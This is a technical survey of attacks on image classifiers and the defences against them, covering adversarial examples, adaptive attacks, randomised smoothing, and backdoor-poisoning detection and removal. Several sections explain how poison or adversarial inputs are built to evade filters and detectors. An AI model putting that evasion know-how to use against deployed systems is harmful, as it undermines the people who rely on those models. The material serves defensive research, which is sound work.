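A classifier's owner can't choose which attack to face, so a defence that stops only existing attacks offers little protection. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that almost no designers tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen recent defences they examined, using only known techniques.

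The defences' designers had often tested them with an adaptive attack made for an earlier defence, or with one that maximised a quantity that could rise without bringing the model closer to an error. Tramèr and colleagues did better with simpler attacks. They identified the one or two components on which a defence depended and chose a loss that directly measured the attack's success. When the gradient was unreliable, they sometimes used attacks that need only the model's scores or labels. Several designers had claimed that their method improved adversarial training, but many of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

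Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. RobustBench nevertheless needs a single test for all its models. That test is AutoAttack, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts. Two are versions of PGD, one with the ordinary loss and one with a loss based on ratios of differences between scores. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change these ratios, so that trick doesn't work against the second version. The third part looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model.

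AutoAttack's first large trial covered more than 50 defended models. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test defences, reports that AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack is still a fixed test that a defence can pass for the wrong reasons, which is partly why RobustBench excludes some kinds of defence. Hidden gradients can also be hard to spot. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), models with a noise-removing network in front kept 80% to 90% accuracy under standard PGD, although every part was differentiable and other attacks could break them completely.

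### The best scores so far

In July 2026, the most robust model on each of the four RobustBench lists that Bunzel examined used the technique that Amini and colleagues introduced in *MeanSparse* (2024). The table compares these models with the best ordinary model for each dataset. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
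|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

An attacker with the standard budget can make the best CIFAR-10 model misclassify about a quarter of the test images, including the 6.4% it gets wrong without an attack. An ordinary network misclassifies nearly all of them under the same attack. On ImageNet, the 30 robust models average 73.1% accuracy on clean images and 46.7% under attack, so the top model is well ahead of the rest.

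The newest models on the lists date from 2024, so the lists may be out of date. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a vision transformer that reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 epochs of training. Its robust accuracy is within a third of a percentage point of the record, and it makes a third fewer errors on clean images than the record holder. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the best robust accuracy rose from 44% to 71% over six years. It has risen only about four points since then.

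The top scores may also be slightly too high. MeanSparse modifies a network that has already had adversarial training, setting an internal feature to its average whenever the feature is close to that average. This removes small variations that an attacker could use, but it also makes the network's response flat in those places, so a gradient attack may get less information there. Amini and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that avoids changes MeanSparse would remove, and tried it on a small CIFAR-10 network. The attack lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD did, but the network was still more robust with MeanSparse than without it. This is good evidence that MeanSparse improves robustness, but not that AutoAttack accurately measures the improvement on the much larger models in the table.

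A perfect score isn't a sensible target either. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the images with which AutoAttack fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. A change of 8/255 can make people, as well as the model, see something else in a blurry 32-by-32-pixel image of a horse. The study was small, but it suggests comparing the 75% with about 90% rather than 100%.

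### Cleaning or rejecting the image

Adversarial training requires the owner to retrain the model, which is expensive. *Purification* leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the attacker's noise from each image first. The most common method adds enough random noise to the image to mask the adversarial pattern, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps. Adding too little noise leaves some of the attack in place, while adding too much erases details that the classifier needs.

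Purification involves a long chain of calculations and random choices, two of the features that had misled earlier evaluators. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that purification's robustness collapsed once they calculated the gradients correctly and allowed for the randomness. Earlier tests had used flawed gradients through the diffusion steps and had often purified each attacked image only once. *DiffHammer* independently reached the same conclusion.

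A single trial is misleading because the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. Suppose the classifier gives a wrong label after 20% of purifications of some adversarial image. A test with one trial will probably count the image as safe, but an attacker who submits it ten times succeeds at least once with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. A majority vote over many purifications would stop that attacker, but the defence still failed because an attacker with correct gradients can find images that most purifications don't repair.

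The owner can also try to detect adversarial images and refuse to classify them. A detector might look for unusual activity inside the network or check whether the label changes when someone adds a little noise. If $D$ is the detector's measure of suspicion, an adaptive attacker simply includes it in the search:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda D(x+\delta)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors in 2017, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), and Tramèr and colleagues later evaded several more. One of their methods perturbs the attacked image until its internal features match those of an ordinary photograph from another class, so the detector receives activity that looks natural. Poison Frogs used the same kind of matching to disguise training images.

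Even against attackers who don't adapt, a detector has to raise very few false alarms. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 95% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones will raise about 100 false alarms for each attack it catches.

### A guarantee from random noise

None of these tests can rule out a better attack. *Randomised smoothing*, which Cohen and colleagues established in 2019 for Euclidean budgets, gives a mathematical guarantee instead. The owner makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

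The toy classifier shows where the guarantee comes from. Noise on the pixels gives the score a standard deviation of $\sigma\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the list of weights. A ship with score $s$ therefore keeps its label in a share of noisy copies equal to

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The ship's distance from the boundary is $s/\|w\|_2$. Rearranging the formula gives that distance without any need to know the weights:

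$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For a complicated network, $R$ is a lower bound on the distance rather than the exact value, so no smaller change can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. This is because, among all classifiers that give the right answer on a share $p$ of the noisy copies, the one with a flat boundary needs the smallest shift to lose its majority.

With randomized smoothing, noise of standard deviation 0.25 and a top-class probability of 0.99 give a certified $L_2$ radius of $0.25\times2.33\approx0.58$. No attacker can change the answer with a perturbation shorter than that, even if they know all the weights. But changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 1.74, three times the radius. If every value can change, the guarantee holds only for changes of up to about 2.7/255 per value.

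The owner has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the owner can be 99.9% sure that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is still only 0.95, for a hundred times the computing. Stronger noise enlarges the radius more effectively, but it hides the picture. To certify a length of 1.74 with $p=0.99$, the owner would need noise with a standard deviation of 0.75, or three quarters of the range from black to white.

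According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, certified radii in May 2026 were typically still smaller than perturbations that people can't see, and these methods needed substantial extra computing. Neural network verifiers are programs that try to prove directly that no permitted change alters a prediction. Their proofs are only as reliable as the programs, and Talluri mentions that a test called SoundnessBench revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

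### Changes outside the budget

Both adversarial training and smoothing protect against a stated kind of change up to a stated size. Protection can disappear quickly just beyond that limit. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger ones. Comparisons between models also depend on the limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied it, all ten ImageNet models they ranked under the per-pixel measure moved by at least two places.

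Attackers can also choose a different kind of change. Talluri describes a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks in which the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, even if their average robustness had improved. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained an ImageNet network on photographs covered with faint geometric patterns. It learned to cope with patterns of other shapes but not with new colours. Six people shown patterned photographs got more than 93% right, even with the most opaque pattern.

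Making a model resist faint noise might also make its categories more human-like. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. For each pair of models, they searched an image generator's output for pictures that the two models confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' labels, with ten people judging each picture.

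The majority choice of the other viewers predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time, while each model matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average across the four models had to be 50%, because each picture compared two models and a person's answer could match only one, so the finding is that no model did noticeably better than the others. A model that categorised images as people do could have matched their answers about 86% of the time.

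Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models that hadn't been used to make the pictures, so their average agreement with people wasn't forced towards 50%. On average, these models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust models didn't agree with people noticeably more often. Because the researchers selected pictures on which robust models disagree, these figures don't show how often such errors would occur in ordinary photographs. They also tested no ordinary models, so the results don't show whether adversarial training had brought the models' categories closer to people's. Earlier work on smaller images suggests that it does, because people tended to side with the robust model when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

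Adversarial training controls a model's predictions only in a small region around each training image. If the pixel values of two CIFAR-10 photographs typically differ by a quarter of the brightness range, the Euclidean distance between the photographs is about 14, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That is eight times the length of the largest change allowed by an 8/255 budget. Training against that budget doesn't directly determine where the label should change between the two photographs.

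## Defences that clean the training data or change the training

Someone who trains a classifier on other people's pictures can examine every training image and control how the model learns, unlike someone who only uses the finished model. But Khaddaj and colleagues argued that the trainer can't recognise poisoned data without assuming something about how it differs from clean data, and an attacker can try to violate that assumption.

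### Same label, different reasons

A backdoored network may label two images "speed limit" for different reasons, because one shows a speed-limit sign and the other shows a stop sign with the attacker's sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, assumed that this difference would show in the network's last hidden layer, which holds the values from which the network calculates its scores. Their method, *activation clustering*, has five steps:

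1. Train a network on the untrusted images.
2. Record the activity of the last hidden layer for each training image, and sort the records by class.
3. Compress each record to about ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Decide whether either group is poison, then remove it or correct its labels.

K-means splits even a clean class into two groups, so a further test is needed to decide whether either is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train a new network without one of the groups and see how it classified the excluded images. When 15% of an MNIST class was poisoned, the new network assigned at least 90% of the poisoned digits to their true class. When the excluded group was clean, it mostly classified the images as labelled.

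With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on road signs, and almost none when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to make it more varied. These attacks all used visible patches and wrong labels, and poisoned a large share of the target class.

### The direction in which poison stands out

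In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) also look at a network's internal activity, but they find the direction in which each class's images vary most. They assume that poisoned images differ enough from clean ones, on average, to determine that direction.

Let $r_i$ be the list of internal values for image $i$, and $\bar r$ the average over its class. Put the differences $r_i-\bar r$ in the rows of a matrix $M$. The *top right singular vector* of $M$ is the direction $v$, of length 1, that makes $\|Mv\|$ as large as possible. Each image gets the score

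$$\tau_i = \big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The owner removes the images with the highest scores from each class and retrains. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the owner thinks the class could contain.

To see why $v$ can point towards the poison, suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, the two groups have the same covariance $\Sigma$, and their averages differ by $\Delta$. The covariance of the whole class is then

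$$\Sigma + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

As a small example, suppose a class has 100 images with two internal values each. In the clean images, both values average 0, and the first has variance 4 and the second variance 1. The poisoned images have the same variances, but their second value has a higher average. The table shows how the poison changes the variance of the whole class.

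| Poisoned images | Average second value in poisoned images | Variance of first value | Variance of second value | Does $v$ point towards the poison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 2.96 | No |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 3.25 | No |

In the first row, the average score is 2 for clean images and 82 for poisoned ones. Removing the 15 highest-scoring images would almost certainly remove all ten poisoned images, along with five clean ones. In the other rows, $v$ aligns with the first value, which does not differ between clean and poisoned images, so the scores cannot separate them. An attacker can therefore avoid detection by using fewer poisoned images or by making them less distinctive.

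Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if $\|\Delta\|^2 \geq 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction. In the first row this would require a distance of about 15.5, so the method works at a smaller distance than the proof requires.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, using poisoned images with wrong labels and small triggers, some only a single pixel. When they added 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, at most seven remained after filtering. Before filtering, the triggers succeeded between 89.8% and 99.9% of the time. Afterwards, the retrained networks gave the target label to triggered images about as often as a network trained on clean data. The same calculation failed on raw pixels because photographs vary too much, so the method needs the network to amplify the trigger first.

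### Poison that blends in

Both methods do worse when the trigger covers the whole image. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found that the methods identified patch triggers well but performed poorly on blended pictures, SIG's stripes and two other attacks.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents poison designed to avoid forming a separate group. The attacker puts the trigger on images from every class, gives some of them the target label and leaves the correct labels on the rest, so the network cannot fit the training data by relying on the trigger alone. The attacker also uses weakened, varied triggers in training and the full trigger at test time.

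The toy classifier with a marker shows why this still works. Suppose 100 stamped images of class A are labelled B, another 100 keep the label A, and the content of each image contributes −5 to its score. Training raises the marker's weight to 5, where stamped images score 0 and the two sets' effects on the weight cancel out. A marker of the strength used in training therefore gives neither class an advantage. A marker twice as strong adds 10 instead of 5, so the score rises to +5 and the attack succeeds.

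Qi and colleagues tested their attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 images that had the target label. The table gives the attack success rate after the defender filtered the data and retrained. SPECTRE is a later, stronger filter that also uses robust statistics.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 99.9% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
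| Blended picture | 89.0% | 87.8% | 58.6% | 5.7% |
| Turner and colleagues | 93.6% | 62.2% | 40.8% | 1.6% |
| Qi and colleagues, blended | 76.5% | 76.0% | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Qi and colleagues, patches | 97.5% | 97.5% | 93.1% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE stopped all the older attacks but neither of the new ones. However, hiding an attack can weaken it. With 450 correctly labelled images instead of 150, the blended attack's success rate without a defence fell to 56.5%. The new attacks also became much easier to detect when the attacker used 1,000 images with the target label.

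Filtering can lower a model's accuracy when the training set is not poisoned. Filtering by spectral signatures discarded 15% of one such set, and clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

### Poison that the network learns first

Li and colleagues based their defence on how quickly a network learns poisoned and clean images. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss during training. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean images fell gradually.

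Turner and colleagues had found that wrongly labelled images have an unusually *high* loss, but they measured it with a network trained only on trusted images. Such a network classifies a stamped truck as a truck, so the label "ship" produces a high loss. A network trained on the poisoned data soon learns to associate the stamp with "ship", and the same image then has one of the lowest losses.

*Anti-backdoor learning* uses this difference in three steps:

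1. For the first 20 of 100 passes, lower the loss of each image as usual while it is above 0.5, but raise it whenever it falls below 0.5. Clean images tend to stay near that value, while poisoned images fall so fast that many end up below it.
2. Set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. For the remaining passes, lower the average loss on the other images while raising it on the isolated ones.

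With $D_c$ for the other images and $D_b$ for the isolated ones, the third step minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_c}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{D_b}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

If 10% of the data is poisoned and the owner isolates 1% of the data, deleting the isolated images would still leave at least nine tenths of the poisoned images in the training set. But all the poisoned images have the same trigger and target label, so unlearning the link between the two on a few images can cancel the link the network learns from the rest.

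Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7% with the defence. Even when half of the training images were poisoned, a patch trigger succeeded only 5.0% of the time. Unlike the undefended networks, the defended ones were also trained with random cropping, flipping and masking, which may have weakened some triggers. This difference can't explain most of the fall, because another defence with the same training left the average at 75.1%.

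The assumption fails when clean images are as easy to learn as the poison. Li and colleagues' defence was less effective against blended pictures, which still succeeded 16.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 24.6% on road signs. They suggest that such triggers resemble patterns in ordinary photographs. The method is also less suitable when very few images are poisoned. If CIFAR-10 contained 20 checkered images, it would isolate 500 images, at least 480 of them clean.

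### A decoy that absorbs the trigger

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also relies on triggers being easy to learn, but its defence doesn't need to identify the poisoned images. It adds a small second branch that runs from the image to the final classifier, alongside the main network. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, this branch had only two convolutional blocks, enough to learn a simple trigger but not much about the image classes. After training, the owner deletes the branch to try to remove the backdoor with it.

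During training, the prediction is a weighted average of the main network's prediction $P_m$ and the decoy's prediction $P_d$:

$$P = \frac{H_m}{H_m+H_d}\,P_m + \frac{H_d}{H_m+H_d}\,P_d$$

$H_m$ and $H_d$ are entropies, which are high when a prediction is uncertain, so the less certain branch gets more weight. If the decoy learns an easy clean image first, the main network still has to learn it. With fixed equal weights, the defence stopped a patch trigger, but clean accuracy fell to 82.2%, from 89.9% with the full method.

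This weighting alone would also make the main network learn the trigger, so Zhu and colleagues add four terms to the loss. Two push the branches towards different internal features and different predictions. The third keeps each branch away from the features the other learned in the previous pass, and the fourth keeps the decoy close to its own earlier features. When the researchers left out any one term, at least one of five attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time.

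The full method reduced the success rates of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 to about 1% or less. Clean accuracy on unpoisoned data was 90.4%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training, and training took about 27% longer. On CIFAR-100, five attacks succeeded 0.01% of the time on average. Anti-backdoor learning did much worse in the same comparison. SIG's stripes still succeeded 97.6% of the time, although the method's designers, Li and colleagues, had reduced this to 0.09% on CIFAR-10. Anti-backdoor learning also lowered clean accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 to 70.4%, whereas Li and colleagues had reported 88.4% with the same network design. Its performance may depend heavily on the details of training.

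Zhu and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence. In one attempt, they calculated noise of up to 8/255 that made poisoned images harder to learn, and in another, the noise stopped the decoy from learning them. Both attempts worked on the attacker's own copy but failed against a newly trained network, with success rates of 0% and 0.01%. The noise apparently didn't transfer from one training run to another.

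This is encouraging, but in research on adversarial perturbations, the attacks that designers use to test their own defences have often been too weak. The attack of Qi and colleagues, which wasn't among the ten tested, would be a more direct test because it includes correctly labelled images that carry the trigger, which prevent a simple rule from fitting the poison. Zhu and colleagues themselves expect that more complex triggers could be too hard for the decoy to capture.

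### A guarantee from many separate models

Another approach makes an assumption about how much poison there is, but not about what it looks like. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training images into $k$ separate groups and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each image to a group based only on the image itself, for example by the remainder when the sum of its pixel values is divided by $k$. The models then vote on the class of each test image.

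Adding or removing one training image changes only one group, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 700 of 1,000 models vote "ship" and 200 vote "truck". The attacker does most damage by turning "ship" votes into "truck" votes, which shrinks the lead by two each time. After 249 changes, "ship" still wins by 451 to 449. A 250th change would produce a tie, which the system settles by a fixed order of the classes. In general, if class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the number of changes that can't alter the answer is

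$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, one removal and one insertion, because the altered image may end up in a different group. The 249 changes therefore cover 124 altered images.

The owner can calculate $\rho$ from votes that the poison may already have affected. If the attacker made no more than $\rho$ changes, undoing them wouldn't change the answer. But the owner has to guess how many changes the attacker made.

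The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals for which at least half of all test images were still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
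| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |

When 1,000 models were used on CIFAR-10, each learned from about 50 images and was right less than a quarter of the time, so a vote of 700 to 200 would be unusual. The best guarantee on CIFAR-10 covers only four altered images, fewer than the 20 in the checkerboard attack. In practice, more altered images might not change the vote, but this isn't guaranteed.

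The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. The owner can then start by learning general features from all the images, without their labels. With this method, 1,000 models reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and guaranteed that the predictions for at least half of the test images would not change if an attacker changed up to 392 labels. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) improved this kind of guarantee by calculating exactly how many labels an attacker must change to flip each model's vote, rather than assuming that one is enough. With this calculation, ten models could tolerate up to 26.5% more changed labels on CIFAR-10 than 1,000 models could with the older one, but it applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks.

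Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe partitioning as the state of the art against general poisoning. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends it by using each image to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that each model learns as efficiently as possible from its few images. More data-efficient training would then be the main way to improve the results.

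These guarantees compare the model's prediction with the one it would have made without the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that they stop a backdoor only if the trigger wouldn't have worked on the clean models. A natural backdoor or an adversarial perturbation can still cause every model in the vote to misclassify an image. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore certifies robustness to changes in the training data and the test image together. It builds on differential privacy, which limits how much any one training image can influence the model.

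### Why wrong labels are easier to catch

A person or a trusted model can notice a wrong label even if the trigger is faint. The mislabelled image is also unusual inside the network, because it is labelled as the target class but shows content from another class.

Correct labels remove both clues. Even the test that Chen and colleagues found most reliable would fail. A network trained without the suspicious group would classify a poisoned ship as a ship, which matches its label, so the owner would wrongly conclude that the group was clean. In tests by Qi and colleagues, activation clustering found all the wrongly labelled patches but only a third of the poison from Turner's attack.

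*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral filter on poisoned images that have correct labels and don't show the trigger. The researchers specified which class was poisoned and let the filter remove 135 of 800 images, more than the 100 that were poisoned. For most pairs of classes, the filter removed none of the poisoned images.

Correctly labelled poison isn't always harder to find, since SPECTRE removed all of Turner's poisoned images. Some clean-label attacks, such as Poison Frogs, use images that look like one class to a person but have the internal features of another. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence that compares each image's label with the labels of the images with the most similar features. These poisoned images stand out because their neighbours have a different label.

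### Records of where images came from

Provenance controls don't depend on what poison looks like or how a network learns it. Carlini and colleagues proposed content hashes, which can reveal that someone has replaced a picture since the dataset was published. The hashes can't detect poison that was already there when the publisher calculated them, or show whether a picture's label is right.

Limiting the dataset to trusted sources reduces the number of people who could have added poison, but it excludes many useful pictures. A dishonest employee could still tamper with the images. A small trusted collection takes less work to check and can help test the rest of the data.

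A record of each picture's source also helps after an attack. If one contributor turns out to be dishonest, the owner can remove all of that person's pictures and retrain, without having to recognise the trigger.

Finding the dishonest contributor is harder. Some older defences removed data and checked whether the model's accuracy improved. Chen and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for backdoors, because the owner has no test images with the trigger, and removing the poisoned data hardly changes accuracy on ordinary images.

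An owner could also combine provenance with voting by putting all the pictures from one source in the same group. A dishonest source could then change only one vote, however many pictures it supplied. This would not protect against someone who buys hundreds of expired domains and so appears to be hundreds of sources.

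## Defences that inspect, repair or shield a trained model

Someone who downloads a finished classifier can't filter its training images or change how it learned. Even checking the training data wouldn't be enough, because, as *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out, an attacker can write a backdoor directly into the weights, in one case within 74 milliseconds. The defender usually has the weights and a small set of clean, labelled images, but doesn't know what the trigger looks like. That leaves three options: look for a backdoor in the model, try to remove it, or check each image before the model classifies it.

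### Searching for the trigger

A small sticker can send any image to a backdoor's target class, while sending every image to another class should take a much larger change. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, use this difference to look for the trigger. They describe a possible trigger by a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern replaces the image there:

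$$x'_i = (1-m_i)\,x_i + m_i\,\Delta_i$$

For each class $t$, they search for the smallest mask that works on a set of clean images:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x L\big(\theta, x', t\big) + \lambda\sum_i m_i$$

The first term falls as the model assigns more of the altered images to class $t$. The second term is the total size of the mask, and the search adjusts its weight $\lambda$ so that the model still assigns more than 99% of the altered images to $t$.

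The last step is to check whether one class needs an unusually small mask. Suppose a ten-class model has mask sizes of 12, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The median size is 69, and the median absolute difference from it is 6.5. Multiplying 6.5 by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation, about 9.6. The smallest mask is 57 below the median, so its *anomaly index* is 57/9.6, or 5.9. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor if the index of an unusually small mask exceeds 2. If the smallest mask were 52 instead of 12, its index would be only 1.8 and Neural Cleanse would not report a backdoor.

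In the original tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. But the search doesn't always find the attacker's trigger. In one face recogniser, the trigger covered about 3,500 pixels, and the search found a pattern with a mask size of 311 in a different part of the image.

The threshold of 2 causes false alarms. If mask sizes follow a normal distribution, each clean class has about a 2.3% chance of being that far below the median, so about a fifth of clean ten-class models would fail the test. *Neural Cleanse* reports that the test wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes in a face recogniser. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found that it flagged 16 of 50 CIFAR-10 models that had been trained on at most ten poisoned images and had no working backdoor. Some of these alarms may come from natural backdoors. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that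 the search could produce a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned, and that the trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane.

### Why faint triggers escape the search

Mask size measures how much of the image the pattern replaces, which is a poor guide to how visible the pattern is. On a 32 by 32 image, a white square of four by four pixels has a mask size of 16. A second picture blended over the whole image at a ratio of 0.2 has a mask size of $0.2 \times 1{,}024 \approx 205$, although a person might not notice it. In Wang and colleagues' tests on road signs, white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels (a mask size of 196) escaped detection because ordinary classes needed masks of similar size. A faint trigger spread over the whole image can therefore escape detection unless the model also responds to a smaller pattern.

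*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports an anomaly index of 0.81 for a CIFAR-10 model with a faint trigger, lower than the 1.32 of a clean model. Warping triggers are even harder to find, because no fixed pattern can reproduce them. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) make the same point about triggers that change an image's style.

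The defender can also search for whole-image noise and measure its size by Euclidean length. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) combines this with a search for patches, and reports that the combination easily detected every attack tested except those using WaNet's warp and one whose trigger changes each class to a different one.

An attacker can also hide a backdoor by adding others. The outlier test failed when more than 8 of the 43 road-sign classes had their own triggers, because small masks were no longer unusual. The search still recovered the triggers, so a person looking at them could have recognised the problem.

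Yu and colleagues inspect the model's final layer instead of searching for triggers. This layer computes the score for class $t$ as $w_t \cdot h + b_t$, where $h$ is a list of features. While the model is learning the backdoor, each poisoned image pushes the target class's weights towards the image's own features and raises the class's bias, so the target class tends to end up with unusual weights, an unusual bias or both. Their program, DFBScanner, combines several measures of how unusual these values are. In a test with more than 5,000 backdoored models, it found 97.17% of backdoors and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models, taking about a millisecond per model. They report that Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days for a model with 250 classes.

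Even that false-alarm rate would matter to a website that screens thousands of models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, there would be about ten false alarms for each backdoored model found. The researchers also chose the measures that best detected existing attacks, and someone who controls the training could try to evade them by keeping the final layer looking ordinary.

### Removing the backdoor from the weights

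Gu and colleagues found neurons in their poisoned road-sign detector that were active only when the trigger was present. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) bases a repair method on this finding. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes the neurons that respond least, and trains the remaining network further on clean images (*fine-tuning*). This completely stopped most of the targeted attacks in the paper, but an untargeted attack on traffic signs still succeeded 29% of the time, down from 99%. When the attacker had prepared for pruning, it succeeded 37% of the time.

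The neurons that recognise a trigger can be hard to separate from the rest. Wang and colleagues found that in one layer of a road-sign model, the 1% of neurons most closely linked to the trigger were enough to activate the backdoor. But to stop it, they had to remove about 30% of the layer's neurons, which lowered accuracy on clean images by five percentage points.

Clean images never change the marker's weight in the toy classifier, so fine-tuning on them alone can't reduce it. The defender can reduce it by stamping the marker on images of class A and labelling them as A. When the marker's weight is 7, these images get a score of 2 for class B, and each one pushes the weight down with a strength of 0.88.

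Fine-tuning on clean images can weaken a backdoor, because real networks share weights between the trigger and ordinary content, but the effect can be small. Wang and colleagues tested this on four models with BadNets-style patches, and one pass of fine-tuning on clean images left attack success rates between 93.3% and 95.7%. When they added the recovered trigger to a fifth of those images and kept the correct labels, the rates fell to between 0.1% and 6.7%. This works only if the search has found a pattern close enough to the real trigger.

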